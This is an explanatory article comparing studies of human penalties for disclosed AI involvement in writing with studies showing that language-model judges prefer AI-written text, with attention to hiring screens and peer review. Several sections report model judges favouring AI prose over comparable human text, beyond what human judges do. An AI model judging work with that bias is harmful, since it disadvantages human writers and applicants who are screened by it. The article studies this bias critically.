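# Human penalties for disclosed AI work and model preferences for AI-made work

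## What are the two findings, and do they measure the same thing?

Employers, journals and schools now use both people and AI systems to judge written work, and many of the people who submit that work write it with AI. An applicant might draft a cover letter with ChatGPT and send it to a large employer, where a language model scores it 84 out of 100, high enough for it to go to a recruiter. The recruiter likes the letter, then notices that the applicant ticked a box disclosing the use of AI and lowers the rating, even though the letter hasn't changed.

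Researchers have studied human penalties for AI work and model preferences for it mostly in separate experiments. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) found, across 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, that people rate creative writing lower when they believe AI wrote it or helped to write it. Michigan Ross, Berg's business school, puts the average drop at 6.2%. When language models choose between two items, one described by a person and the other by a model, they tend to favor the one the model described. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that, on average, they do so more often than people do.

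The two experiments varied different things, so as they stand they do not support the conclusion that people dislike AI's work while AI likes it. Raj, Berg and Seamans kept the text fixed and changed what readers believed about its author. They measured a disclosure penalty, which is the fall in a rating when the judge learns that AI made, or helped to make, the work. Laurito and colleagues changed the text and told their judges nothing about authorship.

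### What a model judge does

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to process and produce ordinary language. They can also assess a piece of work when given instructions on what to look for. A model used this way is called a model judge. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the practice, defines it by its output, which may be a score, a ranking or a selection.

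Much of the early interest in using models as judges came from chatbot testing. Existing benchmarks were poor at measuring which open-ended answers people prefer, so *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested strong models such as GPT-4 as judges and compared their judgments with human preferences.

Most of what follows involves two kinds of instruction, and *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example of each. In the scoring version, the model rates a single answer from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and returns one whole number with no explanation. In the choosing version, the model compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or declares a tie only if it cannot tell them apart. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a paper on grading mathematics, comparison is the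 usual way to collect the preferences that developers use to train models. Grading needs single scores because a student's mark has to mean something without another student's answer for comparison. Résumé screening can use either format. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a screening framework, describes model judges that score candidates one at a time, rank a group of them, or pick one.

A preference can look larger when judges choose between two texts than when they rate each one. A judge who finds two letters almost equally good must still choose, so a slight preference, repeated over hundreds of pairs, can produce a lopsided tally. The same preference might move the average on a 100-point scale by one point. Comparing a 6.2% drop in human ratings with the share of pairs in which a model picked the AI text therefore doesn't show which tendency is stronger.

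Model judges are already used outside the laboratory. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, list essay grading, the screening of job applications, code review, and the assessment of dialogue and creative writing among their uses. It is harder to say how common they are in hiring, because surveys tend to cover AI in general, including résumé parsers and interview schedulers. *The State of AI in HR 2026*, based on a December 2025 survey of 1,908 human resources professionals by SHRM, their professional association, put the share of organisations using AI in recruiting at 27%. In a June 2026 survey by Resume Genius, 58% of American hiring managers said they used AI to screen applications. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because SHRM counted organisations and Resume Genius counted individual managers. Resume Genius also sells résumé-writing software, so it has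 a commercial interest in the subject. Still, 58% of the same managers had also received AI-generated résumés or cover letters, which suggests that the opening case is an ordinary one.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers in its full review phase one AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI review included no score or recommendation, and the senior committee members who decided which papers advanced to the second phase could give it as much weight as they liked. The organisers clearly labelled the review as AI-made, but the label did not indicate whether a person or an AI had written the paper.

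AAAI-26 and the cover letter are both examples of a mixed pipeline, a decision process in which people and models judge the same work. At the conference they judged it in parallel, while in the hiring case the model screens the letters first and the recruiter sees only those that pass.

### Three conditions and what the subtractions isolate

To find out whether judges are reacting to the work or to its supposed author, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the other constant. Haverals and Martin did this with *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in ninety-nine styles. They took thirty of these versions in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in the same thirty styles. Then 556 people and 13 language models saw the passages in pairs and chose the one that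 better fitted the named style.

The pairs appeared under three conditions:

- **Blind.** The passages carried only the letters A and B. Nothing in the task mentioned AI.
- **True labels.** One passage carried Queneau's name and the words "Human-written", the other the words "AI-generated" and the name of GPT-4.
- **Reversed labels.** The same two labels changed places, so that GPT-4's passage appeared under Queneau's name.

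Each person saw only one condition, so that nobody could notice the labels moving and guess the purpose.

Suppose judges pick the AI passage 60 times in 100 in the blind condition, 45 times with true labels and 70 times with reversed labels.

The blind result, ten points above an even split, reflects the text effect, which is the difference in judgement between AI-made and human-made versions when the judge isn't told who made either. This effect includes everything on the page, such as better sentences, a familiar tone or length, and the blind condition alone cannot separate these. Laurito and colleagues tried to separate quality from bias by giving the same unlabelled pairs to human research assistants. They reasoned that if the AI text really is a better pitch, people should prefer it too, and only the models' additional preference should count as bias. That works to the extent that the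 preferences of only 13 assistants can stand in for quality.

Even in a blind comparison, where the experimenter withholds the author's identity, the prose may give it away. A recruiter who has read four hundred letters that month will have suspicions about which ones AI wrote. Laurito and colleagues did not assume that their models recognised AI writing, or test whether they did. They tested only whether the stylistic traces of authorship shifted the models' choices. Their subject also differs slightly from self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above that of other models or of people, because in many of their pairings one model chose among texts that a different model had written.

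The AI passage gets 15 fewer picks with true labels than when judged blind, and 10 more with reversed labels, which credit it to Queneau. The gap between true and reversed labels is therefore 25 picks. Since the passages are the same, the gap can only come from the statement of authorship. It measures the label effect, which is the change in a judgement caused by a statement of who made the work, with the work itself unchanged. Haverals and Martin use this gap as their headline measure. It is a sensitive test, but it overstates what an employer would see after introducing a disclosure rule. Such a rule doesn't credit AI work to humans. It only moves judges from blind to true labels, a shift of 15 picks in the example.

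These imaginary judges preferred the AI passages until someone told them which ones they were. A researcher who ran only the true-label condition would miss that preference. They would see the judges pick AI passages 45 times in 100 and report a mild distaste for AI writing.

A simpler way to isolate a label effect is to give each reader one text and nothing to compare it with. In the first experiment by Raj, Berg and Seamans, according to their *Online Appendix*, every participant read one of six poems, all by ChatGPT. Some participants were told that ChatGPT had written the poem and others that "a poet" had, and all of them rated its quality, its creativity and how much they enjoyed it from 1 to 7. Because no poem was by a human, no difference in ratings between the two groups could come from the writing. Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, instead used a single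 news article by a human author and added, for some readers, a line saying that AI tools had assisted. They gave the article to 1,970 people and two language models.

The two experiments have different baselines. The comparison group in the poetry experiment was told that a human wrote the poem, while the comparison group in Cheong and colleagues' news experiment read only a note on when the statistics were last updated. The gap in the poetry ratings can therefore combine a penalty for AI authorship with a bonus for stated human authorship. The gap in the news experiment is closer to the effect of adding a disclosure to a page that said nothing about who wrote it.

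### The four cells

Two kinds of judge and two kinds of effect make four separate things to measure.

| Judge | Text effect: the text differs, nobody states who wrote it | Label effect: the text stays the same, the stated author differs |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | Research assistants choose between unlabelled human and AI descriptions (Laurito and colleagues) | Readers rate a ChatGPT poem as the work of ChatGPT or of a poet (Raj, Berg and Seamans) |
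| **Models** | Language models choose between unlabelled human and AI descriptions (Laurito and colleagues) | Language models rate a news article with or without a line about AI assistance (Cheong and colleagues) |

The familiar contrast between human distaste and machine favouritism compares the label effect in people (top right cell) with the text effect in models (bottom left). Both the judge and the quantity being measured change, so the contrast cannot show that people and models differ. The same findings would appear if people and models had identical tastes, both liking unlabelled AI prose and marking it down once it was labelled, or if they responded in opposite ways to both the text and the label. To distinguish these possibilities, we need the other two cells, the text effect in people and the label effect in models.

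Predicting what happens to the cover letter also requires those cells. If the application form never asks about AI, the model scores the letter and the recruiter reads it without a label, so the disclosure penalty doesn't apply, however large it is in experiments. The outcome depends on the text effect in the model and then on the text effect in the recruiter.

If the form does ask about AI use, much depends on whether the model receives the answer. If the employer gives it the whole application, including the ticked box, the label effect in models applies during screening, and a strong effect could get the letter rejected before a recruiter reads it. If the software shows the answer only to the recruiter, as in the opening case, the human penalty applies to a letter that has already passed screening. Even then, the size of the penalty alone doesn't determine the result, because a recruiter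 who would have liked the AI letter much better than its rivals can mark it down and still invite the applicant to interview.

Even results for all four cells would not be enough for a forecast. Adding a text effect from one experiment to a label effect from another assumes that the two do not interact, but a label may well change how a judge reads a sentence as well as how many points it gets. Results for poems and product descriptions also may not apply to job applications. Haverals and Martin, like Cheong and colleagues, reduce the problem by giving people and models the same material, but the people and models judged it separately, and no model decided which passages a person would read.

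That selection matters when a model screens application letters and a recruiter sees only the ones it passes. If most of those letters come from applicants who used AI and said so, a recruiter who takes the same few points off each of them doesn't change how they rank against each other.

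## How much do people mark down work they are told AI made?

Between March 2023 and June 2024, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing, which provide the most reliable measurement of the recruiter's reaction in the opening case. They preregistered the experiments, filing their plans before collecting the data, and randomly chose which readers saw the writing credited to AI.

The average drop of 6.2% would lower a story's rating from 5.0 to about 4.7 on a seven-point scale. *The authenticity penalty*, a trade-press summary of the research, also gives the gap as a Cohen's d of 0.24, which is small, roughly a quarter of the usual spread in ratings between readers. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the one who believed a human wrote the story would give the higher rating about 57 times in 100, where 50 would mean no penalty. But the drop was consistent,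 reaching statistical significance in 14 of the 16 experiments.

### What failed to shrink the penalty

The first results suggested a narrower penalty. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) reported no meaningful effect for short stories but a penalty for emotional poems written in the first person. Raj and colleagues took this to mean that readers object to AI when the content seems distinctly human, but they withdrew the paper in June 2024 after new data changed the results. Researchers designed many of the later experiments to find conditions under which the penalty would grow, shrink or disappear.

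| What the researchers varied | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|
| First-person or third-person narrator | No consistent change |
| Poetry or prose; positive, negative or neutral emotion | No consistent change |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not in the repeat |
| Instructions to judge artistry, or to judge quality and coherence | No change |
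| An article about AI's abilities, read beforehand | No change |
| A name, a gender and a human-sounding description for the AI | Larger in one experiment, unchanged in the others |
| AI as sole author, or a person using AI | About the same size |

The experiments with non-human characters show why the repeats mattered. If readers mind AI most when a story is about human life, they should mind it less when a story is about aliens. The first test found a significant effect in that direction, but it disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with new stories and 3,510 people. In the repeat, stories about animals also drew a larger penalty than stories about people on two of the three ratings.

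Haverals and Martin also found a bias of similar size when they changed their label to "written by an award-winning AI".

The last two experiments are the most relevant to anyone deciding whether to disclose AI use. They credited each piece to a person, an AI model, or a person using an AI model. The final experiment replaced ChatGPT's stories with winners of a *Writer's Digest* short story competition from 2018 to 2022 and gave them to 1,572 readers. Ratings fell by 0.393 when the researchers credited AI alone, and almost as much, by 0.390, when they credited a person using AI. The stories were prize-winning human work, so weak AI prose can't explain the drop.

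The participants were paid online raters in the United States, judging writing they had not chosen to read and would not have to act on. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, adds that the recruitment platform tends to attract fairly tech-savvy people. The human author was usually described only as "a participant in a prior study", so the results don't show what would happen to a known writer with a reputation to lose.

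### The authenticity explanation

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* attributes the drop to authenticity: readers who believe AI was involved find the writing less authentic and therefore appreciate it less. The evidence is a mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing an effect into a part that runs through some intermediate variable and a part that does not. Eight of the experiments measured perceived authenticity, and *The authenticity penalty* gives the pooled figures. The calculation goes like this:

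1. Compare the ratings of readers who saw the AI label with those of readers who saw the human label. The difference is the total effect, −0.327.
2. Compare how authentic the two groups found the writing. The AI group found it less authentic, by about 0.48 if one works back from the other figures.
3. Hold the label constant and see how ratings rise with perceived authenticity. The coefficient is 0.611.
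4. Multiply the results of steps 2 and 3. This gives the indirect effect, −0.292, which is the part of the drop that runs through authenticity.

The remaining gap is −0.034, which is too small to distinguish from zero. It is the expected difference between two readers who saw different labels but found the piece equally authentic. Perceived authenticity therefore accounts, statistically, for about 89% of the penalty.

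Readers were assigned labels at random, so steps 1 and 2 show that the AI label caused lower ratings and lower perceived authenticity. Step 3 shows only a correlation, because readers were not assigned at random to find a story authentic. A reader who dislikes AI might enjoy the story less and then give low marks on every question that follows, including the one about authenticity, which would produce much the same correlation. Some readers may also use "authentic" to mean little more than "written by a person", in which case the supposed explanation partly restates the label.

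The other measures in the experiments give some reason to doubt that authenticity is what explains the penalty. In the early experiments that tested explanations, the AI label shifted every candidate the researchers measured, and several, including effort and meaningfulness, accounted for the penalty as authenticity later did. Authenticity has the best record because it accounted for the penalty in every experiment that included it, while a measure of threat to the reader's identity never did.

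But a variable that passes this test may not cause the penalty. In several experiments, readers' opinion of the author's emotional capabilities also accounted for the penalty in the mediation analysis. If a low opinion of AI's emotional capabilities caused the low ratings, raising that opinion should have shrunk the gap. Raj, Berg and Seamans tried this with 1,526 people, some of whom first read an article about how emotionally capable AI had become. The article changed people's beliefs about AI but did not change the penalty, perhaps because it changed their beliefs too little. The researchers did not run an equivalent test on authenticity alone.

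*Human-made vs. AI-generated*, a 2026 experiment on short-form content, suggests that people valued content less under an AI label because they thought less work had gone into it. A "human-made" label didn't make them value it more than no label did. If the same holds for poems, most of the gap in the poetry experiment is a penalty for AI rather than a bonus for the stated human author.

If readers care about effort, an applicant might recover some of the loss by describing the hours spent revising a letter, but this may not help if readers want the writer's own voice.

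### Essays, emails and slogans

Raj, Berg and Seamans found that readers gave the writer no credit for human involvement. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) found that the credit depended on what the human did. The experiment used GPT-3.5, now an old model. 407 people wrote a short essay or story alone, with ChatGPT polishing their draft, or with ChatGPT writing the first draft. Another 786 people then rated the pieces from one to five stars, and about half of them knew how each piece was written.

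Readers rated both essays and stories lower when told that ChatGPT had written the first draft. Disclosing that ChatGPT had only polished the text lowered the ratings of stories but didn't significantly change those of essays. Telling readers that a person had worked alone didn't noticeably change the ratings of either.

The two sets of results may be compatible, because Li and colleagues told readers exactly what ChatGPT had done, whereas Raj, Berg and Seamans told them only that a person had used an AI model. Readers given a vague disclosure, such as a ticked box on an application form, may assume the most extensive use. *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, by Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, describes a 2024 study by Altay and Gilardi that supports this reading. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true and humans had written them,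 because they assumed that AI had done everything without human oversight. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports a small pilot study in which young adults trusted advertisements made "with AI assistance and human supervision" more than "fully AI-generated" ones.

Li and colleagues also checked how disclosure affected rankings, which matter more than average ratings when only a few pieces can win. Among essays, AI-drafted work made up a significantly smaller share of the top 10% and top 20% once readers knew how the writers had worked. Among stories, the rankings barely changed even though average ratings fell. They say this is because ChatGPT's best stories had not stood out much to begin with, and because disclosure lowered the ratings of AI-edited and AI-drafted stories alike.

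Knowing about the AI also made readers' ratings of the same AI-drafted essay or AI-edited story vary more. Readers who were confident in their own writing took 0.32 stars off AI-drafted essays, while less confident readers took off 0.23. Only the confident readers significantly marked down AI-assisted stories. Authors who disclose AI use can therefore expect a lower rating on average, and one that depends more on who reads the work.

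People also mark down everyday messages when they learn that AI was involved. Sahebi and colleagues showed 547 people a work email or social media post in favour of remote work from someone called JT, then told them that JT had written it alone, used AI to refine it, or let AI write all of it. Participants found the messages involving AI less trustworthy and less authentic, and were less willing to rely on the information in them. The researchers call this a disclosure paradox, because the same participants thought it important that people disclose their use of AI.

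The penalty was smaller for short, practical writing. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to rate three slogans for a campaign encouraging people to drink more water. Half were told that a marketing professional wrote the slogans, and the other half that AI-powered marketing software did. Crediting AI lowered ratings of creativity and persuasiveness by about 0.09 points each on a five-point scale, or 0.11 standard deviations. In the American sample alone, neither drop was statistically significant. Unlike most of this research, the experiment used nationally representative samples, so its small estimate deserves some weight.

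The same participants' trust in the supposed author's ability to write a good slogan fell by about 0.37 standard deviations, more than three times the drop in their ratings of the slogans. This difference matters in hiring, where the letter is mainly evidence about the applicant. A recruiter could think less of the applicant without thinking the letter was any worse written.

Ratings also don't always predict what people do. Nikolova and colleagues summarise a 2025 experiment by Abel and Johnson, in which 654 people read the opening of a story by GPT-4. Those who believed it was AI-written rated it lower but were willing to pay just as much to read the ending. Disclosure did, however, affect real charitable donations. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues found that fundraising letters raised donations by similar amounts whether people or AI had written them. The increase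 disappeared once the letters disclosed any AI involvement, whether AI had generated the letter or only edited it. The difference between the two studies may arise because donors have to decide whether to believe the appeal, while readers who pay for a story get it whoever wrote it.

### Where the penalty is absent or reversed

Some experiments have found no penalty. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy and credited it to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert, or to nobody. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift, to judgments of accuracy, or to willingness to share. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because 92% of the people who saw a label believed it. Unlike in the fiction experiments,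 the label described the AI as an expert, and participants were weighing arguments, which don't depend on the author having felt or experienced anything.

*Man vs. machine*, an experiment on research blogs across eleven countries, also found that readers did not distrust text they knew was AI-written. In music, the penalty seems to depend on genre. According to *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a 2026 review, crediting electronic music to an AI composer did not consistently make listeners like it less, but the same credit did count against human-sounding classical pieces.

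People can penalise AI in practical work such as translation, as well as in art. In *Human or machine?*, a 2026 study of people correcting translations, an AI label alone lowered quality scores by 0.65 standard deviations, well over twice the average penalty for creative writing, and raised the number of revisions by 17.8%. When the labels were swapped, 86.67% of the experimental group judged the human translation to be the worse one. That percentage and the others reported with it are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a small group, and the true effect may well be smaller.

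*Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* found that students rated exam questions labelled as ChatGPT's slightly lower for relevance and wording. Average ratings were between about 5.4 and 6.0 out of 7 in every condition, and so many students chose 6 or 7 that the scale may have left little room for a larger difference.

An AI label can be useful evidence when a work implies a factual claim. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-made images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. That is about the size of the penalty for stories, but it would be odd to call it a prejudice, because an AI-generated picture of an event is poor evidence that the event happened. Doubting a poem because AI wrote it makes less sense, since a poem's author does not change whether its words are any good.

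An AI label does not always lower credibility. In an experiment described by The Debrief, the label made accurate information less credible to readers but often made misinformation more credible.

*Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art* (2025) pooled many experiments and found a moderate negative effect on judgments of knowledge and meaning. The size of the effect varied with the participants' age, the style of the art and the source of the images, and much of the variation remained unexplained. The paper concludes that the bias is unlikely to be "a structural phenomenon". For creative prose, it is reasonable to expect a drop of about 6%. For an application letter or a grant summary, the experiments support a guess that disclosure will do some harm, but not an estimate of how much.

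### Is the penalty fading?

Michigan Ross reports that Raj, Berg and Seamans think the penalty could persist, diminish or reverse as AI content becomes more common. People who use AI themselves might become more relaxed about others using it. By early 2026, 43% of American workers had used generative AI in their jobs, according to survey figures cited by Nikolova and colleagues.

Their own experiments show no decline in the penalty over the 15 months they cover. If anything, the early evidence for a penalty was weaker, because the withdrawn 2023 paper found no meaningful penalty for short stories, while the prize-winning stories near the end of the series drew a clear one. But the researchers didn't design the series to track attitudes over time, and they kept changing the texts, labels and questions, so this isn't good evidence that the penalty grew.

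Comparing later studies with the earlier average reveals little about whether the penalty has changed over time, because the studies used different kinds of work and different groups of people. In the slogan experiment, which ran between February and April 2025, the effect was 0.11 standard deviations, less than half the earlier average of 0.24. In the 2026 translation study, it was 0.65.

Comparing people who know AI well with people who don't might show whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more familiar, but the results conflict. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the penalty for AI-drafted work came mainly from readers who knew little about ChatGPT. This fits the idea that the penalty will fade, but the penalty for AI-edited stories came mainly from readers who knew ChatGPT well. Raj, Berg and Seamans found no consistent difference by familiarity. The meta-analysis of visual art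 interprets its age differences as a sign of a generational shift, but it includes only experiments published by September 2024, according to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*.

Some evidence suggests that people's responses to the writing itself have changed. A synthesis on misinformation, described in the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, found that more recent studies report higher perceived accuracy and credibility for AI-generated text. This trend concerns the effect of the text, so better models could produce it even if people disliked AI labels as much as ever.

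A proper test would give the same texts, with the same labels, to a new sample of readers every year. It would also need one group told that a person wrote the piece and another told nothing. As AI use spreads, readers may start to suspect it in everything and mark down unlabelled work too. The gap between labelled and unlabelled work would then shrink even if nobody's opinion of AI had improved. *The Disclosure Dilemma* reports a 2025 experiment by Long et al. in which 1,500 people read public health messages. Readers of the professional-quality messages did not suspect AI when nobody mentioned it.

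## What do people and models prefer when nobody says who made the work?

A reader who sees no label and suspects nothing can judge only the writing, and the same is true of a model. Laurito and colleagues gave unlabelled pairs to both, which allows a direct comparison of the text effect, although the human side of the comparison is small.

The researchers started with human-written descriptions of 109 products on an e-commerce site, abstracts of 100 scientific papers, and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5) wrote competing versions, and the same five chose between these and the originals. All five date from 2024 or earlier, so the results come from models several generations older than those available to employers and journals today. Later studies have looked for the same preference in simulated peer review and résumé screening.

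### Choosing between two descriptions of the same thing

The researchers had GPT-4 reduce each human product description to a list of features, to keep the models from copying its prose. The models wrote their descriptions from that list and the product's title. For papers, they wrote abstracts from the full text with the original abstract removed. For films, they received only the title and year, so they had to rely on what they had learned about the film in training. The models' abstracts were at first two or three times as long as the human ones, so the researchers added a word limit, which made the lengths roughly equal.

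Both texts in a pair described the same product, paper or film, and the instructions asked the model to choose between the items described. The preprint by Laurito and colleagues gives the wording for two of the three tasks. In the product task, a client wanted a decision, so the model had to recommend one product even if they were all "more or less functionally identical". In the paper task, it had to choose one paper for a literature review that had room for only one. The film task asked which film to recommend for purchase. A model that judged only the items would have no reason to prefer either text, and over many pairs it would pick the AI version about half the time.

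The researchers let each model answer in its own words, then used a second query to identify which item it had picked. They excluded answers with no clear choice from the percentages. This usually removed few comparisons, but GPT-3.5 made no clear choice in 44 of 220 product comparisons, and Mixtral made none in 73 of 500 film comparisons.

The order of the texts was a bigger problem, because models often favour whichever item comes first. GPT-4 chose the first film summary about 73% of the time, and Llama chose the first product description equally often. With abstracts, GPT-4 and Qwen slightly favoured the second. The researchers therefore showed the model every pair twice, swapping the order the second time.

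Swapping the order stops position from favouring either author, but position can still hide part of a preference. In an example from Laurito and colleagues, a model automatically picks the first item in 80 of 100 comparisons and picks the AI text in 18 of the other 20. Since the AI text comes first half the time, it also gets 40 of the automatic picks, for a total of 58. That looks like a mild preference, even though the model chose the AI text nine times in ten when position didn't decide the choice. The researchers did not correct their rates for this, so the models with the strongest position bias may have preferred AI text more than their rates suggest.

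The human comparison used only text by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and produced these rates:

| Item | Writer of the AI version | People choosing the AI version | Models choosing the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

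Across all five writers, the models preferred AI text for every kind of item, most strongly for products. This pooled preference was statistically significant for all three kinds of item, with the weakest evidence for papers. Results varied between pairings of writer and chooser, and Laurito and colleagues describe the models' average preference for product descriptions by GPT-3.5 and Mixtral as only slight.

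### Could the AI text simply be better?

A model may prefer AI text because the text is better. A clearer abstract makes it easier to judge whether a paper belongs in a review, and a fuller product description tells a buyer more. Laurito and colleagues therefore treat the rate at which people choose AI text as a plausible upper limit on what quality can explain, and count only the models' excess over that rate as bias. If people and models choose AI text equally often, as they did with GPT-3.5's film summaries, quality could explain the whole preference.

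The limit is rough. A model can compare every feature in two product listings, while a person paid to read many listings may skim, so the model could notice real advantages that the person misses. The preprint acknowledges this possibility, saying that models might be "superhuman" shoppers. People might also reject a useful description because its tone annoys them. In either case, the gap between the two rates would be larger than the models' actual bias.

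The researchers reported in the preprint that, in the product test, models tended to oversell when asked for descriptions attractive to buyers. The judging models still preferred AI descriptions when the researchers used a second prompt without that request. Overselling therefore doesn't explain the models' choices, though it might help explain why people so often preferred the human descriptions.

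The 13 assistants came from an online job board. Only six of them judged each kind of item, so one person with unusual taste could have moved a human rate by several points. The researchers call the exercise preliminary.

Undecided answers are also counted differently in the human and model percentages. The researchers dropped the models' undecided answers, but the counts in Laurito and colleagues' preprint show that the human assistants' "no preference" answers stayed in the total, which lowers the human rate. In those counts, about one in seven judgments on GPT-3.5's abstracts expressed no preference. If the published data had a similar share, excluding them would raise the assistants' 49% to about 57%, close to the models' 60%. The gap for products is far too wide for this to close it.

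When GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as the writer, the share of people choosing the AI version rose by 7 percentage points for products, 12 for papers and 1 for films. Among models, it rose by 23, 18 and 14 points. People apparently saw some improvement in the product descriptions and abstracts, so part of the models' preference probably follows quality. But the models' preference grew more in all three categories, perhaps because GPT-4 wrote in a way that especially appeals to models or improved the text in ways people didn't notice.

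The preprint concluded that the product test showed discrimination but called the paper test inconclusive, because people had also leaned towards GPT-4's abstracts. It added that an abstract is a sample of the paper's own writing, so its style may be fair evidence about the paper, whereas the style of a product description is not evidence about the product. The published article treats the three tests together as strong evidence of bias, but the preprint's more cautious reading fits the numbers better.

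### The exchange with Yu and colleagues

Yu and colleagues responded to the article with a letter, also in *PNAS*. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) defended the choice of human texts, the use of human judges, and the description of the result as a bias about identity.

The choice of texts matters because a model's writing might easily beat careless human writing. Kulveit and colleagues argued that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that academics put great effort into their abstracts. Volunteers write Wikipedia, but many other sites reuse its text, which in their view makes it a sensible human alternative. This defence is reasonable for the abstracts but weaker for the products, since professionals may not have written these 109 descriptions. The problem with the film summaries is that Wikipedia's editors write them to tell readers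 what happens in a film, while the models had to decide which film to recommend for purchase.

Another question in the exchange was whether models favour AI text because it communicates well by human standards. Kulveit and colleagues replied that they had recruited human judges to test this, and that the models' choices still differed from the human ones. They added that without people as the standard, it is unclear what "effective" writing means. Describing models as better than people at writing for other models would not help a person competing for a model's approval.

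Kulveit and colleagues agreed that answering the question requires larger and more varied groups of human judges. Their answer is most convincing for product descriptions, where people preferred one version and models preferred the other.

Kulveit and colleagues originally compared their design with studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers matching applications under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds. In their reply, they softened their claim about identity, calling it a useful frame and accepting another description, in which models react to regularities of AI style and that reaction affects how they judge the product. They maintained that this would still be a mistake and would do the same harm to people who write for themselves.

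Laurito and colleagues raise the possibility that models prefer AI prose partly because human prose sometimes contains signs of the writer's class, ethnicity or nationality, which AI prose tends to lack. If so, the preference would disadvantage some writers more than others, perhaps most of all those who can least afford good AI tools. Their experiments cannot separate this explanation from a general preference for AI style.

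### What readers prefer in fiction

Larger experiments have tested what people like, mostly with fiction and without asking models to judge the same texts. In August 2026, Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* reported that people prefer AI stories to human ones when they don't know who wrote them. This and similar reports are based on *Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. In its main experiment, the researchers told every reader who had supposedly written the story, so the experiment was not blind.

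In a study described in Reason Why's *La paradoja de la escritura con IA*, 1,682 American adults each read one of six stories, all about 1,000 words long. Three came from literary magazines or collections, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on similar themes. The researchers told some readers of each story that a person wrote it and others that ChatGPT did, so the credit was sometimes false.

ChatGPT's stories and the human ones both appeared under both labels, so the effect of the writing can be separated from the effect of the label. On a scale from −3 to 3 for how absorbing the story was, ChatGPT's stories averaged 1.42 and the human ones 1.00 across both labels. Across both kinds of story, those credited to a person averaged 1.32 and those credited to AI averaged 1.10. The difference due to the writing was nearly twice the difference due to the label.

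If the two effects add, an honestly labelled ChatGPT story would score about 1.31 and an honestly labelled human story about 1.11, so readers would still have preferred the ChatGPT stories under full disclosure, despite marking AI down. The highest ratings went to ChatGPT stories that readers believed a person had written, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

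The large number of readers does not make up for the small number of stories, because one unpopular story among the three human ones would lower the average for human writing however many people read it. Stories from literary magazines may also take more effort than online participants want to give. Earlier experiments at the University of Florida favored the human stories. *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes ChatGPT's stories as nearly as good as those by people, and Chu, in *Your next favorite story won’t be written by AI*, reports that readers found the human stories more "transporting" whatever the label. The different result in 2026 could be due to better models or to a different small set of stories.

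In two further experiments, Sears and Weisberg asked 905 people to read stories written by humans and by AI and guess the source of each. Il Foglio reports that 39% of answers were correct in one experiment and 52% in the other. People who said they knew AI well did better, but those who claimed expertise in literature did not.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, ran a blind test whose judges included professional writers. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all with or working towards a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing, to imitate 50 admired authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief as the writers: twenty excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style, and an account of what the passage should contain.

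For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on chosen text. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages and had GPT-4o describe each passage's content. They then trained the model to produce each passage from its description. They left out the passage that the model would later have to imitate.

The same 28 writers then judged pairs of human and AI passages, though never their own work. So did 131 college-educated people from Britain and the United States with no special training. Nobody told either group which passages came from AI. Three writers or five lay judges saw each pair, and the majority decided the winner. When comparing style, the judges also saw the original author's passage.

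| Judges | Quality: AI preferred, prompted | Quality: AI preferred, fine-tuned | Style: AI preferred, prompted | Style: AI preferred, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 17.3% | 62.2% | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Lay judges | 56.0% | 68.9% | 47.3% | 80.0% |

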